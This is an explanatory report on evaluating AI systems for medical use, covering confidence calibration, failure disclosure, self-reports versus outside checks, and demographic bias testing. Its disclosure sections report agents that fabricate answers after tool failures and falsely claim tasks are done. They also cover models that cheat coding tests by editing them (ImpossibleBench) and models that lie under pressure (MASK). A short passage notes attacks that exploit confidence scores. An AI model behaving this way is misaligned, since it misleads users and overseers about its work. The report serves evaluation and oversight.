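A system's confidence is most useful when something unexpected happens, but it may be least reliable then. Its reliability depends largely on whether confidence falls on unfamiliar cases. Suppose the varied system moves to a hospital where half the cases are difficult instead of a quarter. If its confidence still drops to 32% on the difficult ones, it will refer 50 of every 100 cases to staff instead of 25, but only 4% of its remaining answers will be wrong. The staff will have more work and will notice the change.

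The outcome is worse if the system doesn't flag the new cases as difficult. Suppose it receives 10 unfamiliar cases in addition to its usual 100, assigns each a confidence of 96%, and gets only 32% of them right. It now answers 85 of the 110 cases and makes about 10 errors. Its error rate has nearly tripled, to between 11% and 12%, but its average confidence hasn't changed, so staff could discover the problem only by checking a random sample of the confident answers.

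Deliberate attacks undermine confidence scores more directly, because an attacker can look for inputs that produce a wrong answer with high confidence and then reuse them. The varied system's 4% error rate would then no longer hold for answers above the threshold. Conformal guarantees also fail, because cases an attacker has selected don't come from the same source as the calibration cases.

Checking whether repeated answers agree may not help much either. If a model is given the same false sentence on every run, like those added to the medical questions in MedMisBench, it is likely to repeat the same wrong answer, and the agreement would look like confidence. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested works best against errors that vary from run to run, like the three invented birthdays.

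An attacker could also use misleading text in the inputs to lower the system's confidence. If confidence fell below the threshold on most cases, the reviewers might receive 90 cases per 100 instead of 25. They would then have to choose between long delays and hurried checks, even if the system had given no wrong answers.

An evaluator can test for these problems by measuring confidence and accuracy together on altered cases, such as the MedMisBench questions. The evaluator would record the confidence before and after adding each false sentence, then recalculate the AUROC and the error rate above the threshold. If confidence drops whenever the answer becomes wrong, the threshold still protects the user. If confidence stays high on wrong answers, the operator needs a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as comparing a recommended dose with an independent formulary.

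## Does the system say so when it has failed?

A low confidence score warns the user that an answer may be wrong, before anyone knows whether it is. A failure report alerts the user to something that has already gone wrong, such as a search of the laboratory records that timed out. A hospital needs both, because a system can justifiably give a high confidence score at the start of a task and still fail partway through.

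Many kinds of failure can go unreported. An agent may skip a step and describe the work as complete, or fill the gap left by a failed tool call with a guess. It may present a result it never checked, break a rule without mentioning it, or cite a source that doesn't exist. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently written by AI.

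*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a failure that is hard to spot. A database query matches 10,000 records but returns only the first 1,000, and the agent writes its report as if it had received them all. The tool call appears to succeed, so there is no error message.

### Measuring disclosure

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and fails in 100 of them. It reports 40 of these failures, but it also reports a failure in 90 of the 900 cases it handled correctly.

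| | Reported as a failure | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Successes | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The system reports 40 of its 100 failures, a disclosure rate of 40%. It also reports failure on 90 correct outputs, so 31% of its 130 reports are correct. Among the 870 outputs without a report, 60 (6.9%) are wrong.

The last figure matters most to a user, who normally sees an output with no failure report and must decide whether to rely on it. Without failure reports, the user would face a 10% chance that any given output was wrong. An output with no report is only about a third less likely to be wrong than that, and staff have to look into 90 false reports to get this benefit.

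With a failure rate e, a disclosure rate d, and a share f of successes that the system wrongly reports as failures, the general formula is

share of unreported outputs that are wrong = e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

A system with a high disclosure rate can still have a high error rate among the outputs it doesn't report as failures. A system that fails in 500 of 1,000 cases, reports 450 of those failures and makes no false reports has a disclosure rate of 90%, but 50 of its 550 unreported outputs (9.1%) are wrong. A system that fails in 10 of 1,000 cases and reports none of them has a disclosure rate of zero, but only 1% of its unreported outputs are wrong.

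A similar contrast appears in real tests. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made the tools fail in nine ways. It compared the final answer with the correct one in each of 2,100 runs. The last two columns below are calculated from its results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure admitted, or no result | Disclosure rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
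|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 68% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 72% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 49% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 83% | 8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest disclosure rate, but an answer from the small Llama model is more than twice as likely to be wrong as one from Haiku. DeepSeek-V4 and Haiku solve similar shares of the tasks, but a definite answer from Haiku is wrong about three times as often. The disclosure rates are somewhat too high because Kaynar and colleagues counted runs that ended without any result together with open admissions of failure.

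### Failures that come without an error message

Agents usually react to a failure if the tool reports an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, they responded as if something was wrong in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those where the tool's answer was plausible but wrong. They also reported problems that didn't exist in 26.8% of trials, so some of their apparent detections of wrong answers were probably false alarms. If agents raised false alarms at the same rate when they missed a wrong answer, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong answers.

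Incomplete data are especially dangerous because an agent can still produce an answer from them. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Across all the tasks, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% of runs where access to a file was denied.

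Those two faults affected different tasks, so the researchers also ran a comparison in which the same tool failed at the same point and only what it returned changed. The system gave a wrong answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when the tool explicitly refused.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disclose tool failures in 16 fictional company and public systems, including banking and medical results. Each question asked for a value that the model could get only from a tool, such as an account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin level, and the tool always returned something unusable. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not answering. For example, a model might say that it has no access to account balances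 when it has a tool for looking them up and the tool returned a garbled number.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses to 14.1% of the 688 questions in the main analysis. The rate was zero when the tool's reply was marked as an error, but 45.3% when the reply was marked "ok" and the value had been replaced by the word "redacted". Sethi and colleagues examined nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed.

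The researchers then added an instruction to begin every answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the tool's reply, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. An operator's software can also read the status line and send failed cases to a person.

But every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A hospital that wanted to use the status line would also have to test it on usable results and count how often it wrongly reported a failure.

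### Unreported failures in medical records

*PhysicianBench* (2026) describes a failure that would be hard to notice from the final advice. Claude Opus 4.6 had to assess the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands produced too little hormone because of a pituitary problem. It retrieved the relevant records, but it left a diagnosis code out of its output and confidently concluded that she had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. It recommended a drug that she didn't need and that could raise her blood pressure. A log of tool errors would not have shown the mistake, because the tools had worked.

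Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that discussions of medical AI focus too much on invented facts and too little on patient data that a system fails to find. The difference matters for disclosure because a doctor can check an invented laboratory value against the record, but has no hint of what to look up when a summary omits an allergy.

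Agents can also be wrong about what they have done to a record. Zhan and colleagues tested this with time-outs that all looked the same to the agent, although the new entry had been saved in only half of them. With one model, a simple rule of retrying after each time-out created 51 duplicate entries in the 60 cases where the first attempt had worked. They judged success by the final state of the record, which is a better test than the agent's own account. They did not measure how often agents told the user about a failure, so the study gives no disclosure rate for medical work.

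### Claims of success

The most misleading silent failure is a false claim that the work is done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for such claims in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a typical case, an airline's AI agent says it has processed a refund, but the database contains no refund.

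The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. They claimed success in 36% of these and admitted the failure or handed the customer over in 44%, while the rest were unclear. There were 8,146 real successes, so about 7% of the requests that appeared to be complete were not. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check independently whether the agent's action had worked. Advani suggests that such checks may suppress false claims, but telecom was the only domain that had them, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

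In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification, and told models to follow the specification. A model could therefore pass the tests only by cheating, for example by editing them or writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

On tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when the researchers had changed one expected value, and 54% when they had added a contradictory test. These rates measure how often the model cheated, but not whether it hid the cheating, since a model might cheat and then explain what it did. But anyone who looked only at the test results would take a pass to mean that the code worked.

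When the models could stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. As with the retrieval-status line, many models behaved more honestly once the instructions gave them an acceptable way to report failure. These models date from 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

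### Does the model know that it is wrong?

A system may state something false because it has the facts wrong or because it has a reason to misstate them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates the two by testing the model on the same fact in two ways. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement for a client. Neutral questions, asked several times, establish what the model consistently answers without pressure, which Ren and colleagues call the model's belief.

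Suppose a model is asked whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%. A model that answers "yes" when asked neutrally but "no" under pressure has lied by this definition, while one that answers "no" both times is inaccurate but honest.

The benchmark has 1,500 such examples. Ten prominent models from early 2025 lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of them. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more often, so an operator can't assume that a more accurate model will be more honest.

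MASK covers only part of the problem of silent failure. It counts explicit false statements but not cases where a model withholds the truth, and it deliberately pressures models to lie. An agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table is honest in MASK's sense, so making it more honest wouldn't reveal the error.

### Can training teach a model to admit failure?

Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers, which gives the models no particular incentive to admit a failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that the results of such training are erratic. The team, from Stanford and Anthropic, trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model already admitted many of its failures at the start of training.

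The 20 trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and reported between 26% and 90% of their failures. If a model solves 40% of its puzzles and never reports a correct answer as a failure, about 13% of the answers it doesn't report as failures are wrong at the highest reporting rate, and 53% at the lowest. A developer who compared only the solve rates would see little difference between the models.

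Tiny differences during training were enough to change the disclosure rate. When the researchers changed only how the computer divided up its calculations, which alters the rounding, the rate ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, they stopped one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random choices, and the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour on puzzles it had failed. In the small models, this also lowered the solve rate. The evidence comes mainly from small models and puzzles with a single checkable goal. With larger models, disclosure still varied widely, but so did the solve rate. The result is still a good reason to measure disclosure again after every model update, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

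A more direct approach is to reward a model for admitting failure. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a model to write a "confession" after its answer, with a separate reward for the confession's honesty. The separation matters because a model that lost points for admitting failures would learn not to admit them. But a model can't confess an error it hasn't detected, such as half of a table being missing. The people or programs that grade confessions during training must also recognize incomplete ones, or they may reward a confession that only sounds honest.

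### Is written reasoning evidence?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not match the process that produced the answer. A reviewer who searches it for unreported failures may therefore miss some. Pan and colleagues contrast this written reasoning with older expert systems, whose conclusions followed from explicit rules that an engineer could inspect.

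A tester can plant a hint to check whether a model's explanation includes what influenced its answer. Suppose a model normally answers "routine" to a triage question but changes to "urgent" when the record includes a note that a senior doctor chose "urgent". If its written reasoning discusses only the symptoms, the explanation leaves out what changed the answer. Sethi and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models gave plausible explanations that didn't reflect how they reached their answers.

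Written reasoning can still reduce failures. When Kaynar and colleagues made their agents act without it, the share of runs ending in a wrong answer stated as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. They suggest that reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice when a result looks incomplete.

Other results are less favourable to reasoning. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the reasoning versions of models noticed fewer faults than the non-reasoning versions. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the most false claims of success, used its reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

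An investigator can therefore treat an admission in a system's written reasoning, such as a plan to skip a check, as a useful lead, but shouldn't treat reasoning without one as proof that nothing went wrong. Such admissions may also become harder to find, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

### Self-reports and outside checks

The main argument for self-reports is that a system can write one for every case at little cost, including the many cases that no expert will ever review. An agent also has information that the user lacks, such as error messages from its tools. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its answers matched the researchers' classification in 83.6% of cases.

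Critics reply that whatever caused an error may also distort the system's report of it. A model that misreads a laboratory result will probably misread it again when it reviews its own work, and training may have taught it to sound successful. Models are also generally poor at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to a user's objections or misuse a tool. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about capable AI agents in general matched the models' own behaviour just as well.

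A system can also follow rules without being able to report them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), further training raised models' compliance with a set of rules from 4% to 90%, but their score for listing those rules fell from 0.48 to 0.16 on a five-point scale. An operator should therefore ask for reports on particular events, such as whether the laboratory search returned a complete result, rather than general assurances that the system follows its rules.

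Outside checks have weaknesses too, especially when another language model does them. Advani used five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Even with the full task requirements, none reached an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. They tended to rate a task as complete when the agent's closing message was confident. A much simpler program that looked for telltale word patterns did better. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% using the best judge. But half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms, and it worked less well when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

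Kaynar and colleagues combined a supervising model with ordinary code that compared the agent's figures with the tool results. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. When the agent received only partial data, they fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half a table agrees with the half the agent received. A check needs information from elsewhere to catch that error, such as the number of rows in the original table.

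Passing a warning back to the agent may not be enough. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that agents still reported a suspect figure in 64.4% of the runs in which they received a warning about it. Many mentioned the warning, but a busy reader might see only the figure. It is safer for the software that runs the tools to recheck or withhold the result.

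A badly designed check can hide useful information. Zhan and colleagues' safeguard sometimes replaced a detailed error message with a general statement that verification had failed. In one set of tasks, the model Qwen3.5's forbidden changes to records fell from 12 to zero, but its successes also fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. The model kept repeating invalid requests, apparently because the error messages no longer specified what was wrong.

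Logs that an agent can't edit are the best evidence of whether it called a tool and what the tool returned. A reviewer can use them to find a skipped step or an invented result without relying on the agent's account. As the adrenal case illustrates, they don't show whether the agent interpreted the data correctly.

None of these methods shows how many failures went unnoticed, but an operator can plant known failures and count how many the system discloses. If a hospital truncates 200 test laboratory reports and the system discloses the problem in 80 cases, its disclosure rate for that fault is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 47%. The hospital should also include complete reports to count false alarms. The result applies only to the kind of fault planted.

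For real failures, the overlap between two methods gives a rough estimate. Suppose self-reports reveal 40 failures, an outside check reveals 50, and 20 appear in both sets. The check has found half of the self-reported failures. If it finds failures independently of the self-reports, it has probably found half of all failures, so the total is about

40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together, the two methods found 70 failures, which leaves about 30 that neither found. If both methods tend to catch the same obvious failures, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low. With an overlap of 32, the formula gives about 62 failures even if the true number is 100. This risk is higher when the checker uses the same model as the agent.

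## How can a test detect that errors fall unequally on different groups?

An operator can calculate any of the rates described so far separately for women and men, or for patients from rich and poor districts. If a hospital's alert misses only women, as in the earlier example, comparing the miss rates for women and men exposes a disparity that can't be seen in the overall figures. Deciding which rates should be equal is harder, because in most real populations they can't all be equal at once.

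### The main comparisons

Much of the debate concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the measures on which the two sides relied:

| Measure | What has to be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of people who get a high-risk label |
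| False-positive rate | The share with a high-risk label among people who do not reoffend |
| False-negative rate | The share with a low-risk label among people who do reoffend |
| Positive predictive value | The share who reoffend among people with a high-risk label |
| Calibration within groups | The share who reoffend among people with the same score |

A calibrated score can still have different predictive values for different groups. Suppose everyone labeled high-risk has a score of either 60% or 90%, and in both groups people reoffend at the rate their score predicts. If 80% of one group's high-risk people score 90% and the rest score 60%, then 84% of that group's high-risk people will reoffend. If the proportions are reversed in the other group, only 66% will.

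Selection rates matter most in hiring. Under the four-fifths rule, a US employment regulator's guideline, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate. A program that invites 50% of men and 35% of women to an interview breaks the rule, because 35/50 is 70%. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2020 review that reports such gaps even in hiring tools whose overall accuracy looked acceptable. A gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the applicants' qualifications differed. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

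### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a system that predicts reoffending has a positive predictive value and a sensitivity of 80% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A will reoffend, but only a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk labels (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| All high-risk labels (80% are correct) | 500 | 200 |
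| Wrong high-risk labels | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Among people who won't reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk label as those in group B, even though the label is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

Chouldechova shows that this follows from arithmetic. In a group of N people with a base rate p, the system correctly labels sensitivity × pN of them. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − p)N people who won't reoffend gives

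false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a system has the same predictive value and sensitivity for two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it makes no false positives.

A developer can choose which measure differs between the groups but can't make all of them equal. To lower group A's false-positive rate to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 80%, the developer would have to cut group A's sensitivity to 20%, and the system would miss 400 of the 500 people who reoffend. If the developer instead raised group B's false-positive rate to 20%, group B would have 160 wrong labels and 160 correct ones, so its predictive value would fall to 50%.

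The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to label Black defendants high-risk as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it was about half as likely to label Black defendants low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label had the same predictive value for both groups, and Flores and colleagues showed that the scores were calibrated.

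Chouldechova checked these claims on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found them all correct. The error rates were still unequal with a cut-off of 7 for high risk instead of ProPublica's cut-off, a score above 4 out of 10, which critics had called too low. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. According to the formula, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS was also more sensitive for Black defendants.

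### Choosing a measure

Which error rate to compare depends partly on what happens to people labelled high-risk. Suppose a court adds 12 months to their sentences. People who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group A and 0.6 in group B, a difference of 1.8 months. Chouldechova proves that under such a policy, this difference equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. If the label instead brings help, such as a place in a support programme, the false-negative rate matters more, because the people who lose most are those who need help and don't get it.

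The main argument for equal predictive value and calibration is that a judge or doctor sees only the score, so it should mean the same thing for everyone. Equalising error rates may also require a different threshold for each group, so that two people with the same risk get different labels. Supporters of equal error rates reply that people who would never have reoffended don't benefit from the label's accuracy across their group, and that they are more likely to get a wrong label only because other members reoffend more often.

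Statistics can't settle this disagreement. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, and a score that meets one criterion may still harm groups unequally, depending on how people use it. Bellibatlu and colleagues favour reporting several measures, each with a confidence interval. They also cite research in which training a model to reduce gaps between groups worsened its performance within them. An evaluator should therefore report each group's error rate as well as the gap, because a developer can close a gap by making the system worse for the group it served better.

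### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these comparisons assume that the records contain the outcome that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the records lacked it. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. It predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

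But costs also depend on access to care. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. One can easily see a doctor and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need. A tester who compares the predictions with the actual costs will find no error.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by taking Black and white patients with the same risk score and comparing them on a different outcome, their actual health. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, this means the algorithm was excluding about 60% of the Black patients it should have chosen.

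Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that standard parity checks could not have caught this, because the algorithm was calibrated within each group. A tester needs a second outcome, such as blood pressure or blood sugar readings, that is closer to medical need than the one the developer used. They use the comparison with medical need as a diagnostic aid, not a pass/fail test, which is sensible because the second outcome may be biased too. For example, patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses. Court data have a similar weakness because they record arrests and charges, and police may arrest one group more often for the same behaviour.

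### Changing only the stated identity

Error rates may differ between real groups because their cases differ. A paired test avoids this problem. The tester writes two versions of a case that differ only in the person's stated identity, gives both to the system, and compares the decisions. The tester usually adds a control version that doesn't mention identity. The clinical facts are the same in every version, so base rates can't explain a difference in the decisions.

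Omar and colleagues, who also ran the study of false medical claims, published a test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in triage.

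The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental health evaluation for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for patients with high incomes, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes.

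The effect depended strongly on the decision. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, tested 23 identities on 500 synthetic cases. Recommendations on mental health varied significantly with identity in all nine models, on hospital admission in seven, on further tests in four, and on urgency in two. In those two, the urgency score rose by only about 3% for the affected groups.

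Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ identities, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

The effects were much smaller in a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, showed each model 705 dental X-rays, each with ten combinations of race and sex and two control versions, for a total of 25,380 assessments. The models rated how invasive the treatment should be, from 1 for monitoring to 5 for surgery. GPT-5.4's rating was on average 0.052 higher for Hispanic patients than for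 patients of unstated race, equivalent to about one recommendation in 19 moving up a level. Gemini's was 0.026 higher for Black patients.

Saravi and colleagues call this sensitivity to demographic cues, not clinical bias, because they didn't check which recommendations were correct. The three models agreed on the diagnosis hardly more often than by chance, so the choice of model affected patients far more than their stated race did. The smaller effects don't show that newer models are less biased in general, because the dental test had no question about mental health, where Omar and colleagues found the largest differences, and it didn't vary income or housing.

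The choice of control version also matters. In the main control, the fields for race and sex contained the words "Not stated". For some models, even that wording gave different results from leaving the fields out.

### Flips and their direction

Paired tests often report a flip rate. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender flipped between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions in five proprietary models. The tester has to subtract the flips that come from the models' ordinary inconsistency.

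The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases in a female and a male version, and 100 of the decisions differ. If the woman gets the less urgent rating in 50 of these and the man in the other 50, the system is inconsistent but doesn't favour either sex. If the split is 80 to 20, chance is a very unlikely explanation. McNemar's test uses only the cases that differ. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, it calculates

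(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a result above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. A split of 80 to 20 gives 36, while 60 to 40 gives 4, which only just counts as significant.

Knowing the direction of a difference doesn't show who is worse off, because more urgent care may help one patient and expose another to a needless procedure. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which concerns children in emergency departments, therefore separates undertriage (rating a case as too mild) from overtriage (rating it as too urgent). The pain-management audit also cites a study that compared triage changes with patients' later outcomes. In that study, a psychiatric history, frequent earlier visits, homelessness, age and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Omar and colleagues counted differences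 in recommendations whether or not they would have led to harm, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### When should identity change the answer?

Sometimes a system should give different answers for different groups. A doctor treating abdominal pain should consider pregnancy in a young woman but not in a man, and sickle cell disease is more common in people of African descent. A system that ignored identity would pass every paired test and still give some patients worse care.

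Pairs of questions that should get different answers seem to be a minority. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders examined pairs of questions about the care of seriously ill patients and judged that 91% of the pairs should get the same answer.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is using demographic information appropriately or showing bias. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* tested models that read messages from patients with HIV and identify what is keeping them from taking their medicine. Adding the patient's race and gender changed 18% of GPT-4.1's answers and 19% of those from a model built for the task. In the purpose-built model, 65% of the changes were to "social situation", a category closely linked to the stigma of HIV. According to the study, this may be appropriate, since the same message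 can reflect different obstacles for different people. But the change could also reflect a stereotype. If a patient has run out of pills and the model wrongly attributes the problem to stigma, the patient may be sent a counsellor instead of the prescription they need.

A tester can reduce this ambiguity by having clinicians decide before the test which answers may change with a patient's identity, and by how much. For example, if depression is more common in a group, somewhat more screening may be reasonable, but it would be hard to justify recommending screening for every member of the group regardless of why they came to the emergency department, as GPT-5 did. The test should also include pairs where the answer should change, to reveal when a system ignores relevant facts.

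### False alarms and missed gaps

A test for bias makes errors of its own. It can report a gap that arose by chance or miss a real one. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real gap the power of the test. To have 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs in each group about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Telling an error rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 680 cases per group. To compare miss rates, a hospital would need 680 ill patients per group, and so data on nearly 14,000 patients from each if 5% are ill.

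Many audits use much smaller samples. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the weaknesses they found in medical models, including gaps between groups, recurred in data on credit applications and incomes. Their credit test set had 200 applicants. If these were split evenly into two groups, a test would detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15% only about 19% of the time. If both groups had an error rate of 12.5% in the test, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +9 percentage points, so finding no gap would be almost worthless as evidence that the lender treats both groups alike.

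To show that a gap is small, a tester needs a rule like the one Bellibatlu and colleagues use for a pass, which requires the whole confidence interval to fall within a limit set in advance.

Paired tests need fewer cases because each case serves as its own comparison. Suppose 7% of cases fail only in the female version and 2% only in the male version, again a gap of 5 points. A tester would then need about 280 cases, each in two versions, for 80% power. The test would measure only the effect of stated identity and would miss, for instance, a system that misreads how some patients describe pain.

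Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The early study by Omar and colleagues made 828 comparisons of a group with the control (23 identities, 9 models and 4 questions) at the same level. About 41 would have looked significant even if no model had been biased. The main differences in the published study remained after a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes them much more convincing.

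The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons, so 20 comparisons each get a limit of 0.25% instead of 5%. This makes real gaps harder to find, raising the number of cases needed per group from 680 to about 1,300. Bellibatlu and colleagues use Holm's less strict version, which applies the strictest limit only to the strongest result, then relaxes it step by step for the others, stopping at the first result that fails.

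Reporting only the gap between the best and worst groups exaggerates the differences. If ten groups of 100 people all have a true error rate of 10%, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured rates.

A very large test can also detect gaps that hardly matter. Saravi and colleagues had enough data to find a statistically significant shift of 0.026 on a five-point scale, which may make no practical difference to patients. For the same reason, the share of studies that find bias is a poor guide to its size. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a review in which 93.7% of the studies reported gender bias and 90.9% reported racial bias. A study counts toward these percentages whether it found a tiny difference or a sixfold one, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that found no bias.

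### Does bias get worse under stress?

Stress can produce unequal errors when one group's cases contain more of the things that cause errors. Suppose a triage program makes errors on 10% of clearly written messages and 40% of messages with many spelling mistakes, whoever wrote them. If 2% of native speakers' messages and 20% of other patients' messages have many spelling mistakes, the error rates will be 10.6% for native speakers and 16% for the others. A paired test that changed only the patient's stated identity would not detect this difference.

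The same stress may also increase errors more for one group than for another. For instance, a model might fall back on stereotypes when a record is incomplete or a user insists on a wrong answer.

Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* can help answer this question but doesn't settle it. It uses one language model to rewrite medical exam questions so that they mislead another model without changing the right answer. The attacker, GPT-4, was told to add patient details that appeal to stereotypes and medical misconceptions. One question described a six-year-old African American boy with sickle cell disease. The attacker added a low-income family, immigrant parents who believed in herbal remedies, and a history of frequent hospital visits for minor complaints. If the target model still answered correctly, the attacker read its reasoning and tried again.

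| Model | Original accuracy | After one attack | After four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 33.0% |

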